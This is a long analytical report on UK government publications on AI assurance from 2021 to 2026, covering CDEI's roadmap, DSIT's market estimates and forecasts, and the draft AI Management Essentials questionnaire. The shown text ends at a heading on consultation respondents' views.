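# UK government publications on AI assurance, 2021 to 2026

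## What is AI assurance, and what did the 2021 roadmap set out to build?

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. The idea comes from accountancy, where an auditor checks a company's books so that investors don't have to rely on the directors' word. Between 2021 and 2025, the UK government published a series of documents through which it hoped to create a similar market for AI, with firms checking AI systems on behalf of the people who build, buy or are affected by them. The first was a roadmap published in December 2021 by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body, which set a five-year timeframe for developing this market.

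Take an employer that receives thousands of applications and buys a tool to screen the CVs. The vendor says the tool is fair. The employer cannot see inside it, may have no data scientist on the staff, and has duties under the Equality Act whatever the vendor says. It needs evidence from someone who has looked. A close relative of this case appears in DSIT's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A growing company sifts job candidates with a system it has trained itself. An outside auditor agrees the scope with the staff, obtains data and access, and measures who gets through. Candidates from a certain area turn out to pass more often, which matters because a home address can correlate with ethnicity, age or disability. The auditor recommends changes and helps the developers to make them. (An accountant might wince at that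 last step, since an auditor who helps to repair a system is no longer quite independent of it.)

This invented example contains all three parts of the definition. The auditor measures pass rates, evaluates whether the pattern is unfair, and communicates the result to people who can act on it. This is third-party assurance, meaning assurance by a firm that neither built nor uses the system it checks. The definition also covers assurance within a company, as in another of DSIT's examples, where staff discuss risks in a workshop and internal auditors write the report.

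### Fixed standards and open questions

*Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (CDEI, 2021) divides assurance methods into two kinds. Compliance assurance compares a system with an existing standard. For the CV tool, this could mean checking whether the gap in pass rates between men and women stays within a stated limit. Risk assurance is an open-ended investigation of how a system works and whom it might harm, such as which applicants the CV tool might treat badly and why. CDEI considers independence essential for compliance assurance but optional for risk assurance, where an outsider may bring expertise while the executive in charge still makes the judgement.

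The terms that people most often confuse fall on different sides of this line, or above it:

- An **impact assessment** is a structured attempt to foresee a system's effects, usually with a questionnaire and before the system goes live. It belongs to risk assurance.
- An **audit** examines something that already exists. A compliance audit checks it against laws or policies. A bias audit feeds a system inputs and studies the outputs, for instance two equally good CVs, one under a white British name and one under a South Asian name. CDEI put the bias audit under risk assurance, and complained that people used "audit" loosely for both families.
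- **Certification** is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, organisation or person meets set requirements.
- **Accreditation** is official confirmation that the certifier, tester or inspector is competent. In Britain this is the job of the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS).

A vendor of CV tools could, for example, obtain a certificate from a UKAS-accredited certifier against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for an organisation's AI management system. The employer would then know that the vendor manages its AI in an orderly way, but not whether this particular tool is fair.

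Compliance assurance is weak where no standard exists. The extended version of CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) acknowledged that AI "auditing" at the time was closer to advisory work because it relied so heavily on the auditor's judgement. DSIT likewise wrote in 2024 that "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

### Who published the series

The government set up CDEI in 2018. According to The Record, a news site, it was first discussed as an independent body with statutory power to scrutinise how the public sector uses algorithms, but that idea fell out of favour. By 2021 CDEI was part of the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), and it later moved to DSIT. Its advisory board closed in September 2023 without a public announcement. The minister Viscount Camrose explained in a written answer that the members' fixed terms had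 ended (Parallel Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2023).

On 6 February 2024 CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA), a directorate of DSIT. DSIT said in *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024) that the new name reflected the unit's mission more accurately. In January 2025 DSIT split up the unit and gave the assurance work to its AI Opportunities Unit, according to the RTA's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). DSIT ceased to exist in 2026.

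The main documents are these:

- December 2021: CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*, the plan for the market.
- December 2022: CDEI's *Industry temperature check*, a study of what kept firms from using assurance.
- June 2023: DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a collection of case studies.
- February 2024: *Introduction to AI assurance*, the beginner's guide.
- November 2024: *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, DSIT's report on the market.
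- November 2024: the consultation on AI Management Essentials (AIME), a draft self-assessment questionnaire that the government dropped in February 2026.
- September 2025: DSIT's roadmap for third-party assurance.

### The problem CDEI saw in 2021

CDEI published the roadmap on 8 December 2021 in two versions, a short one for decision makers and an extended one that included the research behind it. That research consisted of literature reviews, comparisons with older assurance trades, workshops, interviews and some pilot projects.

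CDEI distinguished whether people trust a system from whether it deserves their trust. An employer who relies on a biased CV tool misplaces its trust, which harms applicants. An employer who refuses a sound tool out of suspicion loses the benefit. CDEI wanted assurance to produce what it called justified trust, which required solving two problems. The information problem is to establish reliably whether a system is trustworthy, and the communication problem is to give the employer that finding in a form it can use. As evidence that these problems held back adoption, CDEI cited its own business survey, in which over a fifth of the organisations that planned to introduce AI named uncertainty about regulation and legal responsibility as a barrier. Those answers show legal uncertainty, which is only indirect evidence of a need for assurance firms.

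CDEI borrowed five elements of a check from accounting: a relationship between three parties, an agreed subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a conclusion. With the CV tool, the three parties would be the vendor, the assurer and the employer. The subject matter might be the tool's pass rates, and the criterion a limit on the gap between groups. The criterion is the hard part to settle, because CDEI thought a universal standard of fairness very unlikely. It argued that the deciding test is whether the person relying on the assurance accepts the criteria.

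The roadmap describes each group's role and needs. Developers have to show that they build responsibly, and need clear standards to do so. Buyers, whom CDEI called executives, have to make sure that what they buy complies, and need evidence from the vendor. Assurers collect and assess that evidence, and need agreed standards and access. Regulators set requirements and test compliance, and need the skills and mandate to do so. Researchers look for risks and develop techniques, if companies give them access. People affected by the systems, such as job applicants, have no task in this scheme, but need to understand enough to exercise their rights. CDEI expected friction, above all between developers and buyers, because each could deny responsibility by saying they had only made or only used the tool.

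### Six priorities

CDEI found the right ingredients already present, but scattered. It named six areas for work:

| Priority | Situation in 2021 | Proposed action |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Limited, and mostly about reputation | Developers and buyers learn the risks of AI and which of them each must answer for, and seek assurance accordingly |
| Market | Young, fragmented, focused on developers' needs | Government, regulators and companies shape a market that fills skills gaps and corrects weak incentives |
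| Standards | Many efforts, often of the wrong sort for assurance | Standards bodies deliver common ways to measure AI risks, and management system standards |
| Profession | No clear model | Professional and accreditation bodies build routes to a profession together |
| Regulation | Promising work by a few regulators | Regulators translate their concerns into guidelines that an assurer can check |
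| Independent research | Weak links with industry | Companies give researchers room to find risks and develop techniques |

The roadmap started with demand for assurance. CDEI wanted this demand to reflect clear requirements across the whole range of risks, because a company that cares mainly about its reputation can commission checks only where they will make it look good, a practice known as ethics washing. CDEI also wanted outside assurers, because buyers could not count on developers to report honestly on themselves.

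Agreement on performance thresholds, such as how much bias is too much, looked out of reach. CDEI therefore asked standards bodies to begin with management processes and methods of measurement, and to leave the thresholds to be set according to context. An auditor of the CV tool would then have a common way to measure the gap between groups, but the employer or a regulator would still have to decide how large a gap to tolerate.

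An AI assurance profession would take longer to develop. No existing model of a profession wholly suited a field that needs data scientists, auditors and risk managers, and CDEI thought it was too early to choose one. It saw accrediting narrow services, such as a single certification scheme, as a practical first step.

The table assigns nearly every action to organisations other than CDEI. CDEI itself promised to publish a practical guide, build assurance into its projects with police forces, local authorities and defence bodies, support a new AI Standards Hub, advise on regulation, and convene a forum on accreditation with UKAS, BCS (a professional body) and others. It proposed no legal duty to buy assurance. The plan relied on persuasion, customer demand, and whatever existing regulators chose to ask for.

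### Cyber security and the five-year vision

The 2021 roadmap used cyber security as its model throughout. CDEI noted that the UK cyber security industry employed 43,000 full-time workers in 2019 and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy. An international security standard, ISO/IEC 27001, had grown out of a British one, and CDEI hoped that Britain could shape the rules for AI in the same way. It also admired the customs of security research, where outsiders report flaws through known channels and sometimes earn a bounty. The comparison shows that a technical worry can support a large industry. But it is a loose forecast of the size of an AI assurance industry, because the £4 billion covers all of cyber security, including companies that sell defences and don't check systems.

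The roadmap's vision was "a thriving and effective AI assurance ecosystem within the next 5 years". Established professional services firms, start-ups and scale-ups would offer services to build "justified trust in AI". Together with public sector bodies, they would independently verify whether AI systems "do what they claim, in the way they claim". According to the roadmap, the industry "could be worth multiple billions to the UK economy" if it followed the progress of the UK cyber security industry.

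The five years end on 8 December 2026, counted from publication. CDEI did not quantify "thriving" or set a test for "effective". Turnover and jobs give at least a rough measure of "thriving". "Effective" is harder to measure because it would require evidence that assured systems are more trustworthy than those that have not been assured.

In the extended version, CDEI acknowledged that assurance can fail even in mature industries. It cited Volkswagen, which programmed its cars to cheat emissions tests, and the credit rating agencies that gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities before 2008. It also warned that companies might refuse auditors access to their models to protect trade secrets, and that a certificate not based on a standard could create false confidence.

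### Reception

The trade press mostly relayed the announcement. Computing's *UK publishes roadmap to create an 'AI assurance ecosystem'* repeated the government's expectation of a "multibillion-pound industry" but left out the condition about cyber security. It also said that AI technologies must pass verification before deployment, a rule the roadmap does not contain.

Barrance, Kazim and colleagues (2022) gave a fuller response in *Overview and commentary of the CDEI's extended roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*, a review in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*. All six authors had posts at Holistic AI, which sells AI risk assessments and which CDEI had named in the roadmap as an example of a company in that business. Most of the article is summary, but the commentary raises some substantive objections.

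One criticism concerns timing, since certification was a distant goal but assurance firms were already selling their services. Barrance and colleagues argued that without a recognised certificate to point to, an assurer in effect vouches for the system and takes on the risk if it fails, so assurers and developers needed some way to share that risk in the meantime. An assurance company has an interest in making this argument, but the lack of a recognised certificate was a real problem. The review also found the analogies with accounting and cyber security too simple, because both fields are mature and narrower than AI, and standards that take years to write may be out of date by the time they are published. The criticism of the analogies is a little hard on CDEI, which had itself written that no existing professional model wholly fitted. The worry about speed is stronger, and CDEI's choice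 to start with management processes answers only part of it, since a standard for those processes ages slowly because it does not cover how a given model behaves.

The third objection was that private companies had no duty to open their algorithms. Barrance and colleagues thought that work between researchers and industry would need either a mandate or a change of culture. They pointed to New York City, which had passed a law requiring annual bias audits of AI hiring tools, with fines of up to $1,500 for a violation. British employers could choose whether to buy such an audit.

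### From the roadmap to practical guidance

Over the next year, CDEI asked companies why they were not buying AI assurance. Its *Industry temperature check* (2022) draws on two ministerial roundtables, a symposium with the trade association techUK, interviews, and an online survey covering recruitment, finance and self-driving vehicles. It found that staff lacked the skills to spot or reduce AI risks, and that senior managers had often never heard of responsible AI and did not fund it. Buyers could not compare assurers because they used different metrics, and companies hesitated to pay for checks that future regulation might make irrelevant. Many participants preferred outside assurers to internal ones but doubted their consistency, and wanted certification or accreditation to distinguish good assurers from bad ones.

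The findings on recruitment apply directly to the employer with the CV tool. Recruitment organisations often bought their tools from outside and assumed that the supplier had done the necessary checks. Many did not know that they might have to monitor the tools' performance themselves. Lack of demand, the first problem in the roadmap, was still unsolved a year later and ranked as a high-priority barrier in both recruitment and self-driving vehicles.

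The rankings deserve little weight. The survey had only 41 respondents across all three sectors, and its results are slightly inconsistent. Regulatory uncertainty is blank in the recruitment table, but the text beneath describes it as a key barrier. Respondents from the vehicle sector complained that relevant standards did not exist, although one public database held more than 175. The interviews and roundtables are better evidence, but they only show what interested companies think, not how common each barrier is.

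Participants had asked for examples of good practice, so CDEI's *From Roadmap to Reality* (2022) announced a collection of case studies. This collection, the Portfolio, went online on 7 June 2023. It covers eight techniques, from impact assessment to formal verification (a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement), and visitors can search it by sector and technique. Organisations submit their own cases, and DSIT states that inclusion is not an endorsement. An employer can therefore use the Portfolio to see what is on sale, but not whether it works. The Portfolio has 75 entries, according to GOV.UK's page *Document type*, and one of them is a bias audit for the New York law.

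DSIT published the *Introduction to AI assurance* on 12 February 2024, six days after CDEI changed its name. It linked assurance to the five principles in the government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation, which range from safety to redress. Assurance helps to show how a system can meet these principles. The foreword still valued the cyber security industry at nearly £4 billion, the figure for 2019.

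According to the guide, UKAS can accredit bodies that certify, test or inspect, but it cannot accredit firms that offer "assurance as a service", because of a conflict of interest. In 2021 CDEI had envisaged accreditation for assurance providers in general, modelled on law and accountancy firms. A consultancy that advises employers on their CV tools would now need another way to show its quality, and DSIT acknowledged that no chartered professional body yet specialised in AI assurance.

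### Who took up the definitions

The clearest example of uptake is *AI Assurance* (2025), published by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which the regulators for competition, communications, data protection and finance work together. *AI Assurance* quotes DSIT's definition, credits DSIT, and describes where assurance could help firms meet their legal duties. The definition is worded as in the 2024 guide, not the 2021 roadmap, and the forum traces its interest in the subject to its own 2022 report on auditing algorithms. The forum also uses "audit" more strictly than CDEI did, reserving the term for checks on whether a firm complies with laws, industry standards or its own policies.

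Outside government, an article on assurance under the EU's AI Act by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the guide's key sentence. But according to DRCF's *Ensuring Trustworthy AI*, companies that sell assurance told the regulators that they had trouble distinguishing it from other kinds of audit and that the existing definitions would benefit from a review.

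## How large is the UK market, and how good is the evidence in the 2024 report?

In 2021, CDEI predicted an industry worth billions without measuring the existing market. DSIT made the first attempt to measure it in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, published on 6 November 2024, nearly three years into the five-year plan. DSIT estimated that the market had 524 firms, 12,572 staff and £1.01 billion of gross value added (GVA), which is the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they buy in.

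Later papers still use these figures. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), on the Global South, repeats all three, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insurance for AI agents, mentions "more than 500 firms". The figures are the only official estimates of the market's size, but they are less certain than they appear.

### The research behind the report

DSIT drew on four studies by three contractors. Frontier Economics, a consultancy, estimated the size of the market. DG Cities surveyed 1,347 business leaders and managers in seven industries, and interviewed 30 senior people in recruitment, finance and self-driving vehicles. Thinks Insight & Strategy ran focus groups with 35 members of the public.

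Frontier seems to have done the market study quickly. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's procurement site, lists a £159,725 contract with the consultancy under DSIT's AI Assurance Programme, running from late November 2023 to late March 2024. The notice does not mention the study, but the subject and dates fit. A report from Imperial College London dates Frontier's finished assessment to May 2024, so the numbers DSIT called current in November 2024 were at least six months old.

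### What the 524 firms are

AI developers are the largest group, at 225, followed by 182 diversified firms (which sell assurance alongside other services), 84 specialised assurance companies, and 33 "in-house adopters" (which use AI and do assurance work themselves). DSIT left out charities, universities and research institutes because they do not sell commercial services.

Of the 524 firms, 84 specialise in assurance and a couple of hundred are developers. These two groups employ 96% of the workforce. The other 215 firms, two fifths of the total, therefore have about 500 people doing some assurance work, an average of two to three each.

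The 84 specialists produce £0.36 billion of the GVA, or £4.3 million each on average. That is a lot for a group that DSIT described as mostly microbusinesses and small or medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), so a few larger companies probably account for much of it. The remaining £0.65 billion depends on Frontier's judgement of how much of the other firms' work to count, since a developer spends only part of its effort on assurance. DSIT's report does not give this share, or make clear whether it includes a developer's tests of its own models or only the services it sells to others. If the right share were half of what Frontier assumed, the estimate of the market would fall from £1.01 billion to about £0.69 billion.

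Frontier's count of 12,572 people working in AI assurance seems generous when compared with the whole AI sector. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* put AI-related employment at 86,139, so if the two studies covered the same companies, about one AI worker in seven would work in assurance. Their coverage differs somewhat, since a consultancy can sell assurance without being an AI company, but the ratio is easier to believe if Frontier's count includes many engineers who test their own employer's products. Their work counts as assurance under DSIT's broad definition, but it doesn't help an employer who wants an outsider to check a CV tool.

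DSIT's report does not explain how Frontier found the firms either. No official industry code exists for AI, so a researcher cannot take a list from the company register. Frontier Economics' *What do we know about the data assurance market in the UK?* describes how the consultancy handled a similar problem by crawling the web for the descriptions that more than two million British businesses gave of their own services. If Frontier did the same for AI assurance, the 524 are firms that advertise it, and some may have no customers. DSIT also put London's share of suppliers at between 47% and 69%. A range that wide suggests rough methods, because a firm's address is easy to look up.

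### From 17 specialists to 84, and then to 161

DSIT cited the government's 2023 AI sector study as evidence of rapid growth. That study had found only 17 specialised assurance companies, so the number had risen fivefold "in the space of 2 years".

The two counts are probably not comparable. The sector studies look for AI companies of every kind, and the UK government's *Artificial intelligence sector study methodological annex* describes its method of identifying them as experimental. Frontier looked specifically for assurance suppliers, and a search for one kind of firm will usually find more of them than a general survey. A true fivefold rise would also mean the number of specialists more than doubled each year, while Frontier's forecast implies that the value of the whole market grew by less than a fifth. Both could be true if the new firms were very small. The difference in search methods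 is a simpler explanation, though some real growth is likely.

DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives two different counts of firms. In the foreword, the minister Feryal Clark refers to "over 524 companies" in the market, while the introduction says the 2024 analysis identified "an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms". The figure 161 does not appear in the main 2024 report, and no combination of that report's four groups adds up to it. DSIT did not explain the difference, but 524 probably counts every firm that supplies the British market, including branches of foreign companies, and 161 only those based in Britain. If so, more than two thirds of the suppliers would come from abroad, which matters for a policy that aims to build a British industry.

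### Forecasts of £6.53 billion and £18.8 billion

The first forecast in Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* assumes that the market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years. It would then reach £6.53 billion of GVA by 2035, "even if many of the current market barriers persist". Reaching that figure from £1.01 billion in 2024 would require growth of about 18.5% a year. At the same rate, the market would have been worth roughly £430 million in 2019, so on Frontier's figures assurance was already growing two years before the government set out a plan for it in CDEI's roadmap.

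The body of DSIT's report keeps Frontier's condition. In the foreword, the Secretary of State, Peter Kyle, wrote that the market "could move beyond £6.53 billion by 2035 if action is taken". This is defensible, since Frontier did think that removing barriers would push growth above the trend. Most readers, however, took the £6.53 billion itself to depend on action. The trade association techUK (2024) told its members that the market could pass £6.5 billion "if market barriers are addressed", and BCS's *What is AI assurance* explains that the projection assumes action on supply and demand. The UK government's press release, *Ensuring trust in AI to unlock £6.5 billion over next decade*, gave no condition and said that the market was "set to grow six-fold". Because the figure was a forecast of what would happen anyway, a market of £6.53 billion in 2035 would not show that government policy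 had worked.

Ten months later DSIT was using £18.8 billion for the same year, which requires growth of about 30.5% a year. The condition had also changed, and the new figure applies if barriers to the widespread adoption of AI itself disappear. DSIT showed no calculation for it in the roadmap. DSIT was also inconsistent about whether the figure was a minimum or a maximum. It is "over £18.8 billion" in Clark's foreword but "as much as £18.8 billion" in the ministerial statement of the same day, reproduced by Parallel Parliament.

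The reasoning behind the higher figure is that companies buy assurance because they use AI, so more AI should mean more assurance. This is sound, but DSIT supported it in 2024 with a prediction that the UK AI market would exceed $1 trillion by 2035. The government's own sector study put AI revenue at £23.9 billion in 2024, so the prediction implies growth of around thirtyfold. Any weaknesses in that prediction also weaken an assurance forecast that relies on it.

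Other forecasts differ even more. In July 2024 the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, announced a paper in which analysts from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated that assurance could bring Britain over £18 billion a year by 2030. That is close to DSIT's later figure but for a date five years earlier, and the 2025 roadmap does not cite it. The announcement also included a forecast that the world market would reach $276 billion by 2030. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* traces that number to a market study that started from $1.63 billion in 2023, so the market would have to double every year for seven years. The think tank also used a broader definition that included technologies for security, authentication and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend).

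### What businesses and the public know

The survey provides better evidence, but on a narrower question. In *AI Assurance Taxonomies*, Houghton and King (2024) of DG Cities reported that 44% of business leaders whose organisations already used AI felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI complied with UK regulations. DSIT omitted the restriction to organisations already using AI when it quoted the figure. As reasons for discomfort, 52% cited a poor understanding of the UK's regulatory approach and 50% cited a limited understanding of assurance techniques.

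Familiarity with those techniques varied widely:

| Technique | What it involves | Familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Working out what could go wrong, and how badly | 98% |
| Performance testing | Measuring how well a system does its task | 94% |
| Compliance audit | Checking against laws or policies | 94% |
| Bias audit | Comparing a system's results for different groups | 62% |
| Conformity assessment | Showing that a product meets set requirements | 61% |
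| Model card | A short document on a model's purpose, performance and limits | 37% |
| Red teaming | Trying deliberately to make a system misbehave | 35% |

The high figures probably overstate familiarity with AI assurance, because managers already know risk assessments from other areas, such as fire safety. Houghton and King also thought that respondents recognised terms from established business processes. A third of respondents did not know what to call the work of making sure that AI functions as intended, which is odd given that nearly all were familiar with ways of doing it. Houghton and King's summary does not describe how they drew the sample, so the percentages may not hold for British business as a whole.

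Only 10% preferred the government's term, "AI assurance", which one banker called "too woolly", while 30% preferred "AI governance". This is also a problem for the market estimate, because a firm can do this work without calling it "AI assurance".

The focus groups in Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024) involved 35 members of the public, who each attended two online sessions a week apart. They cared as much about who did the checking as about what the checks were, and would not trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit to make. They liked certificates. For most of them, it was enough to know that an independent expert body had certified a product, and they had little interest in the details.

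Such a small group can't show what the country thinks, but it does show how people reason, and this gives reason to doubt that public pressure will produce good audits. If people accept a certificate without asking what is behind it, a weak one may reassure them as much as a strong one. Most participants were also unaware of bias as a risk and struggled to see how software could treat job applicants unfairly, though some from ethnic minorities and some of the more digitally confident did see it. An employer with a biased CV tool would therefore face little pressure from the applicants it rejects.

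### Why DSIT thought the market fell short

DSIT concluded that demand and supply were below their potential. It estimated the gap between what suppliers earned and what customers might spend at £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion. The top of that range is almost five times the bottom, so the estimate supports the claim that unmet demand exists but gives little indication of its size.

On the demand side, most customers bought assurance to protect their reputation and overlooked other risks. CDEI had made the same complaint in 2021. On the supply side, nobody could tell good services from bad. Britain had no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance, and technical standards were still in development. DSIT cited a World Privacy Forum review in which 38% of the AI governance tools examined mentioned, recommended or used faulty metrics that could themselves cause harm.

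Access to models was another difficulty, because outside assurers depend on developers' cooperation. Developers know how they built a model and where it is likely to fail, which helps to explain why they are also the largest group of suppliers of assurance. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that even the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on goodwill. Finally, customers and suppliers used different words for the same things, both between industries and between countries.

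Later work largely supports this diagnosis. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, also finds that demand for independent assurance does not reflect its value and that assurers struggle to get access. techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* lists skills gaps, confusion over what is on offer and barriers to sharing information, even though customers in that field are used to rigorous testing.

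### Persuasion or compulsion

DSIT mainly wanted to raise demand by explaining assurance better. The government had promised binding rules only for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI systems, so the rules would not apply to the vendor of a CV tool.

Four months earlier, the Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024) had argued for going further, recommending a three-year roadmap towards mandatory assurance standards. It claimed that unreliability holds back AI adoption, and that good risk management would save companies money on damage, disruption, insurance and lawsuits.

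One of its examples was the self-driving car. About 93% of Americans have concerns about self-driving cars, and safety is the top concern. DSIT's focus groups also discussed these cars, and their reaction weakens the argument. Participants were still afraid even when they knew someone had checked the car, and many wanted to see other people use one first. Compulsory assurance might therefore not make such cars much more popular, even if it made them safer.

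Frontier's economic analysis offers a better case for making assurance compulsory. One barrier it identified was positive externalities, which are benefits that go to people other than the buyer. An employer who buys a bias audit pays the full cost, but much of the benefit goes to applicants and to other employers who use the same tool. Better information will not fix this, because a perfectly informed employer may still decide not to pay. Frontier listed incentives for uptake among its five areas for policy. DSIT came closest to this by saying it hoped to build the AIME questionnaire into government procurement in the medium term.

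DSIT hoped that guidance would create demand for AI assurance, but its report contains evidence that foreign laws were creating some of that demand. It cites research by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum suggesting that British customers increasingly looked to the EU's AI Act and New York's bias audit law when they sought assurance.

The argument against a mandate in 2024 was that nobody could have said what it should require. Without settled standards or certified assurers, a legal duty would have made thousands of companies buy checks of unknown quality, some perhaps using the faulty metrics that the World Privacy Forum found. A three-year lead time would solve this only if the standards bodies finished on time. Still, unlike an awareness campaign, a date fixed in advance would have given those bodies a reason to hurry and companies a reason to prepare.

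Insurers might press companies to have their AI systems assessed, even without a law requiring it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers have a direct interest in good checks because they pay when an insured system causes damage, whereas an assurer loses little when its judgement is wrong. An insurer could refuse cover to companies whose systems had not been assessed. This pressure would apply only to companies that want insurance against AI risks, and only to harms for which someone can claim.

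### The promised actions

DSIT made four main promises in November 2024:

- An AI Assurance Platform, a single website for guidance, tools and services, including a new "AI Essentials" toolkit of which AIME was the first part.
- A roadmap for third-party assurance by the end of 2024.
- Joint work with AISI on research and adoption, with extra money for the institute's Systemic Safety Grants and a public update by spring 2025 on other ways to fund the AI safety market.
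- A Terminology Tool that would define the terms used in Britain and elsewhere and show how they relate, developed with the American standards institute NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory.

The third-party roadmap appeared in September 2025, eight months late. It mentions neither the Platform nor the Terminology Tool, although both would have served its purpose. By then DSIT had split up the unit that made the promises. Two of the resources intended for the Platform, the *Introduction to AI assurance* and the Portfolio, were online before DSIT announced the Platform, and the government later dropped another, AIME.

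Houghton and King found broad support for the idea of a Terminology Tool among the intended users they interviewed, but no agreement on its form. Among survey respondents, 26% preferred an interactive tool organised by regulatory principle, 21% a glossary, and 21% something linked to the stages of AI development. Some business leaders feared that any technique listed in an official tool would come to look compulsory.

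There is more evidence of the work with AISI. In the 2025 roadmap, DSIT reported that the institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined had piloted secure enclaves, protected computing environments where outsiders can evaluate a model without the developer handing it over. This addresses the access problem directly, but it was only a pilot. DSIT also announced an £11 million innovation fund for assurance, the kind of grant scheme it had said it would explore. But it now described AISI's remit as security risks from advanced AI and evaluations by developers, "as opposed to assurance across the entire AI value chain", so the employer with the CV tool would have to seek help elsewhere.

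## What was AI Management Essentials, and why was it dropped?

The AIME questionnaire came closer to helping an ordinary employer than anything else DSIT announced in November 2024, because a company could fill it in by itself to find out how well it managed its AI. Respondents to the consultation mostly liked the draft, but DSIT dropped it fifteen months after publishing it.

DSIT's draft *AI Management Essentials* (AIME, 2024) was for voluntary use, and using it did not lead to a certificate or count as compliance with any standard or law. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covered an organisation's processes and not its AI products, so a firm could do well on it while using a CV-screening tool that discriminates.

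DSIT wanted to save small firms a lot of reading, so it reviewed the existing frameworks and chose three: ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act, and NIST's Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to handling the risks of AI. It turned their common themes into questions, then tested a prototype in three pilots with industry and three workshops, one of them with SMEs.

### Ten sections, 54 questions

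Each section of the draft opens with a statement of good practice, such as "We effectively manage any risks caused by our AI systems", followed by questions that test it. The draft has 54 questions, including sub-questions.

| Theme | Section | Sample question, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Internal processes | AI system record | Do you keep a record of the AI systems you develop and use? |
| | AI policy | Does your policy help users judge whether AI suits a task? |
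| | Fairness | Have you defined fairness for systems that directly affect individuals? |
| Managing risks | Impact assessment | Do you have a process for identifying effects on people's life opportunities? |
| | Risk assessment | Have you defined conditions under which you would stop using a system? |
| | Data management | Do you document where your training data came from? |
| | Bias mitigation | Do you have records of all the data used to train systems you bought? |
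| | Data protection | Do you record all personal data breaches? |
| Communication | Issue reporting | Can people report problems anonymously or in confidence? |
| | Third party communication | Do you give interested parties technical documentation in a suitable format? |

Firms answer the questionnaire by ticking boxes, mostly "yes" or "no", or "for all", "for some" or "not for any". A firm that answers "no" can often skip the follow-up questions. For example, a firm without an AI policy skips the other four questions on the policy. A firm with none of the processes the questionnaire asks about would answer only about half of it.

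DSIT planned to use the answers to generate a rating for each section and a list of recommended actions, but left both until after the consultation. Respondents therefore had to judge the tool without seeing how answers would be rated. Responsible AI UK (2025), a network of researchers, asked to see the missing parts so that it could comment on the whole tool.

### The model of Cyber Essentials

AIME's name and planned format came from Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certification scheme for basic cyber security. That scheme's online readiness tool takes a firm through one question at a time, and the next question depends on the previous answer. DSIT wanted to turn AIME into a similar decision tree.

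Unlike Cyber Essentials, AIME would not have given firms a certificate to show customers, only a rating of their own answers. Cyber Essentials had also struggled to attract users. *AI Management Essentials (AIME) Consultation* (2025), from the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, cited a DSIT survey which found that only a tenth of organisations had heard of the scheme after ten years.

DSIT was exploring a procurement rule that would require anyone selling AI products or services to the government to complete AIME and demonstrate baseline good practice. This would have created some demand without a new law. But it would have covered the vendor of a CV tool only if the vendor sold to government, and it would not have covered most employers who buy such tools.

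### A small firm fills in the questionnaire

Suppose a firm of 40 people has bought a CV-screening system and uses it for every vacancy. The questions it answers come from the draft, but its answers are invented.

| Question, shortened | The firm's answer | Who holds the information |
|---|---|---|
| Do you keep a record of your AI systems? (1.1) | Yes, after an afternoon spent making a list | The firm |
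| Do you request and receive documentation from providers? (1.4) | Sometimes: the vendor sent a manual but no test results | The vendor |
| Do you have an AI policy? (2.1) | No, so it skips the rest of the section | The firm |
| Can you detect unfair outcomes? (3.3) | Yes: it compares the pass rates of men and women | The firm, if it has data on its applicants |
| Do you assess the risks of your systems? (5.1) | Yes, but without knowing the system's error rates | Both |
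| Do you train or develop your own AI? (6.1) | No, so it skips to a question about contracts | The firm |
| Do you act against bias related to the training data? (7.1) | Not for any: it has never seen the data | The vendor |
| Do you have records of all the training data? (7.2) | Not for any | The vendor |

The firm can write a policy, list its systems and count who gets through by itself, but it depends on the vendor for information about bias in the training data. The draft had a flaw here, because a firm that answers "not for any" to question 7.2 skips question 7.3, on whether it checks the vendor's data for harmful bias. DSIT's note to 7.3 suggests asking the developer for the results of a bias audit. This is probably the most useful advice in the questionnaire for a small buyer, and it doesn't require any records of the training data. The firm might still read the note on a paper form,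 but it would never see it in a decision tree.

CIPL (2025), a data policy think tank funded by a law firm and more than 85 companies, noticed part of the problem. It thought that few firms could answer yes to question 7.2, because many vendors do not provide such information, and that a "no" in a decision tree would affect the rest of the result. It suggested asking instead whether the firm had reviewed whatever documentation was available, which would have let the firm in the example continue.

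ICAEW complained that question 1.4 did not indicate which documents to request. It proposed that vendors share their own AIME answers with customers or supply reports from outside assurers. Small buyers would then have had a standard reason to ask vendors for third-party assurance, which would have connected the questionnaire to the assurance market DSIT wanted to build.

### What the respondents thought

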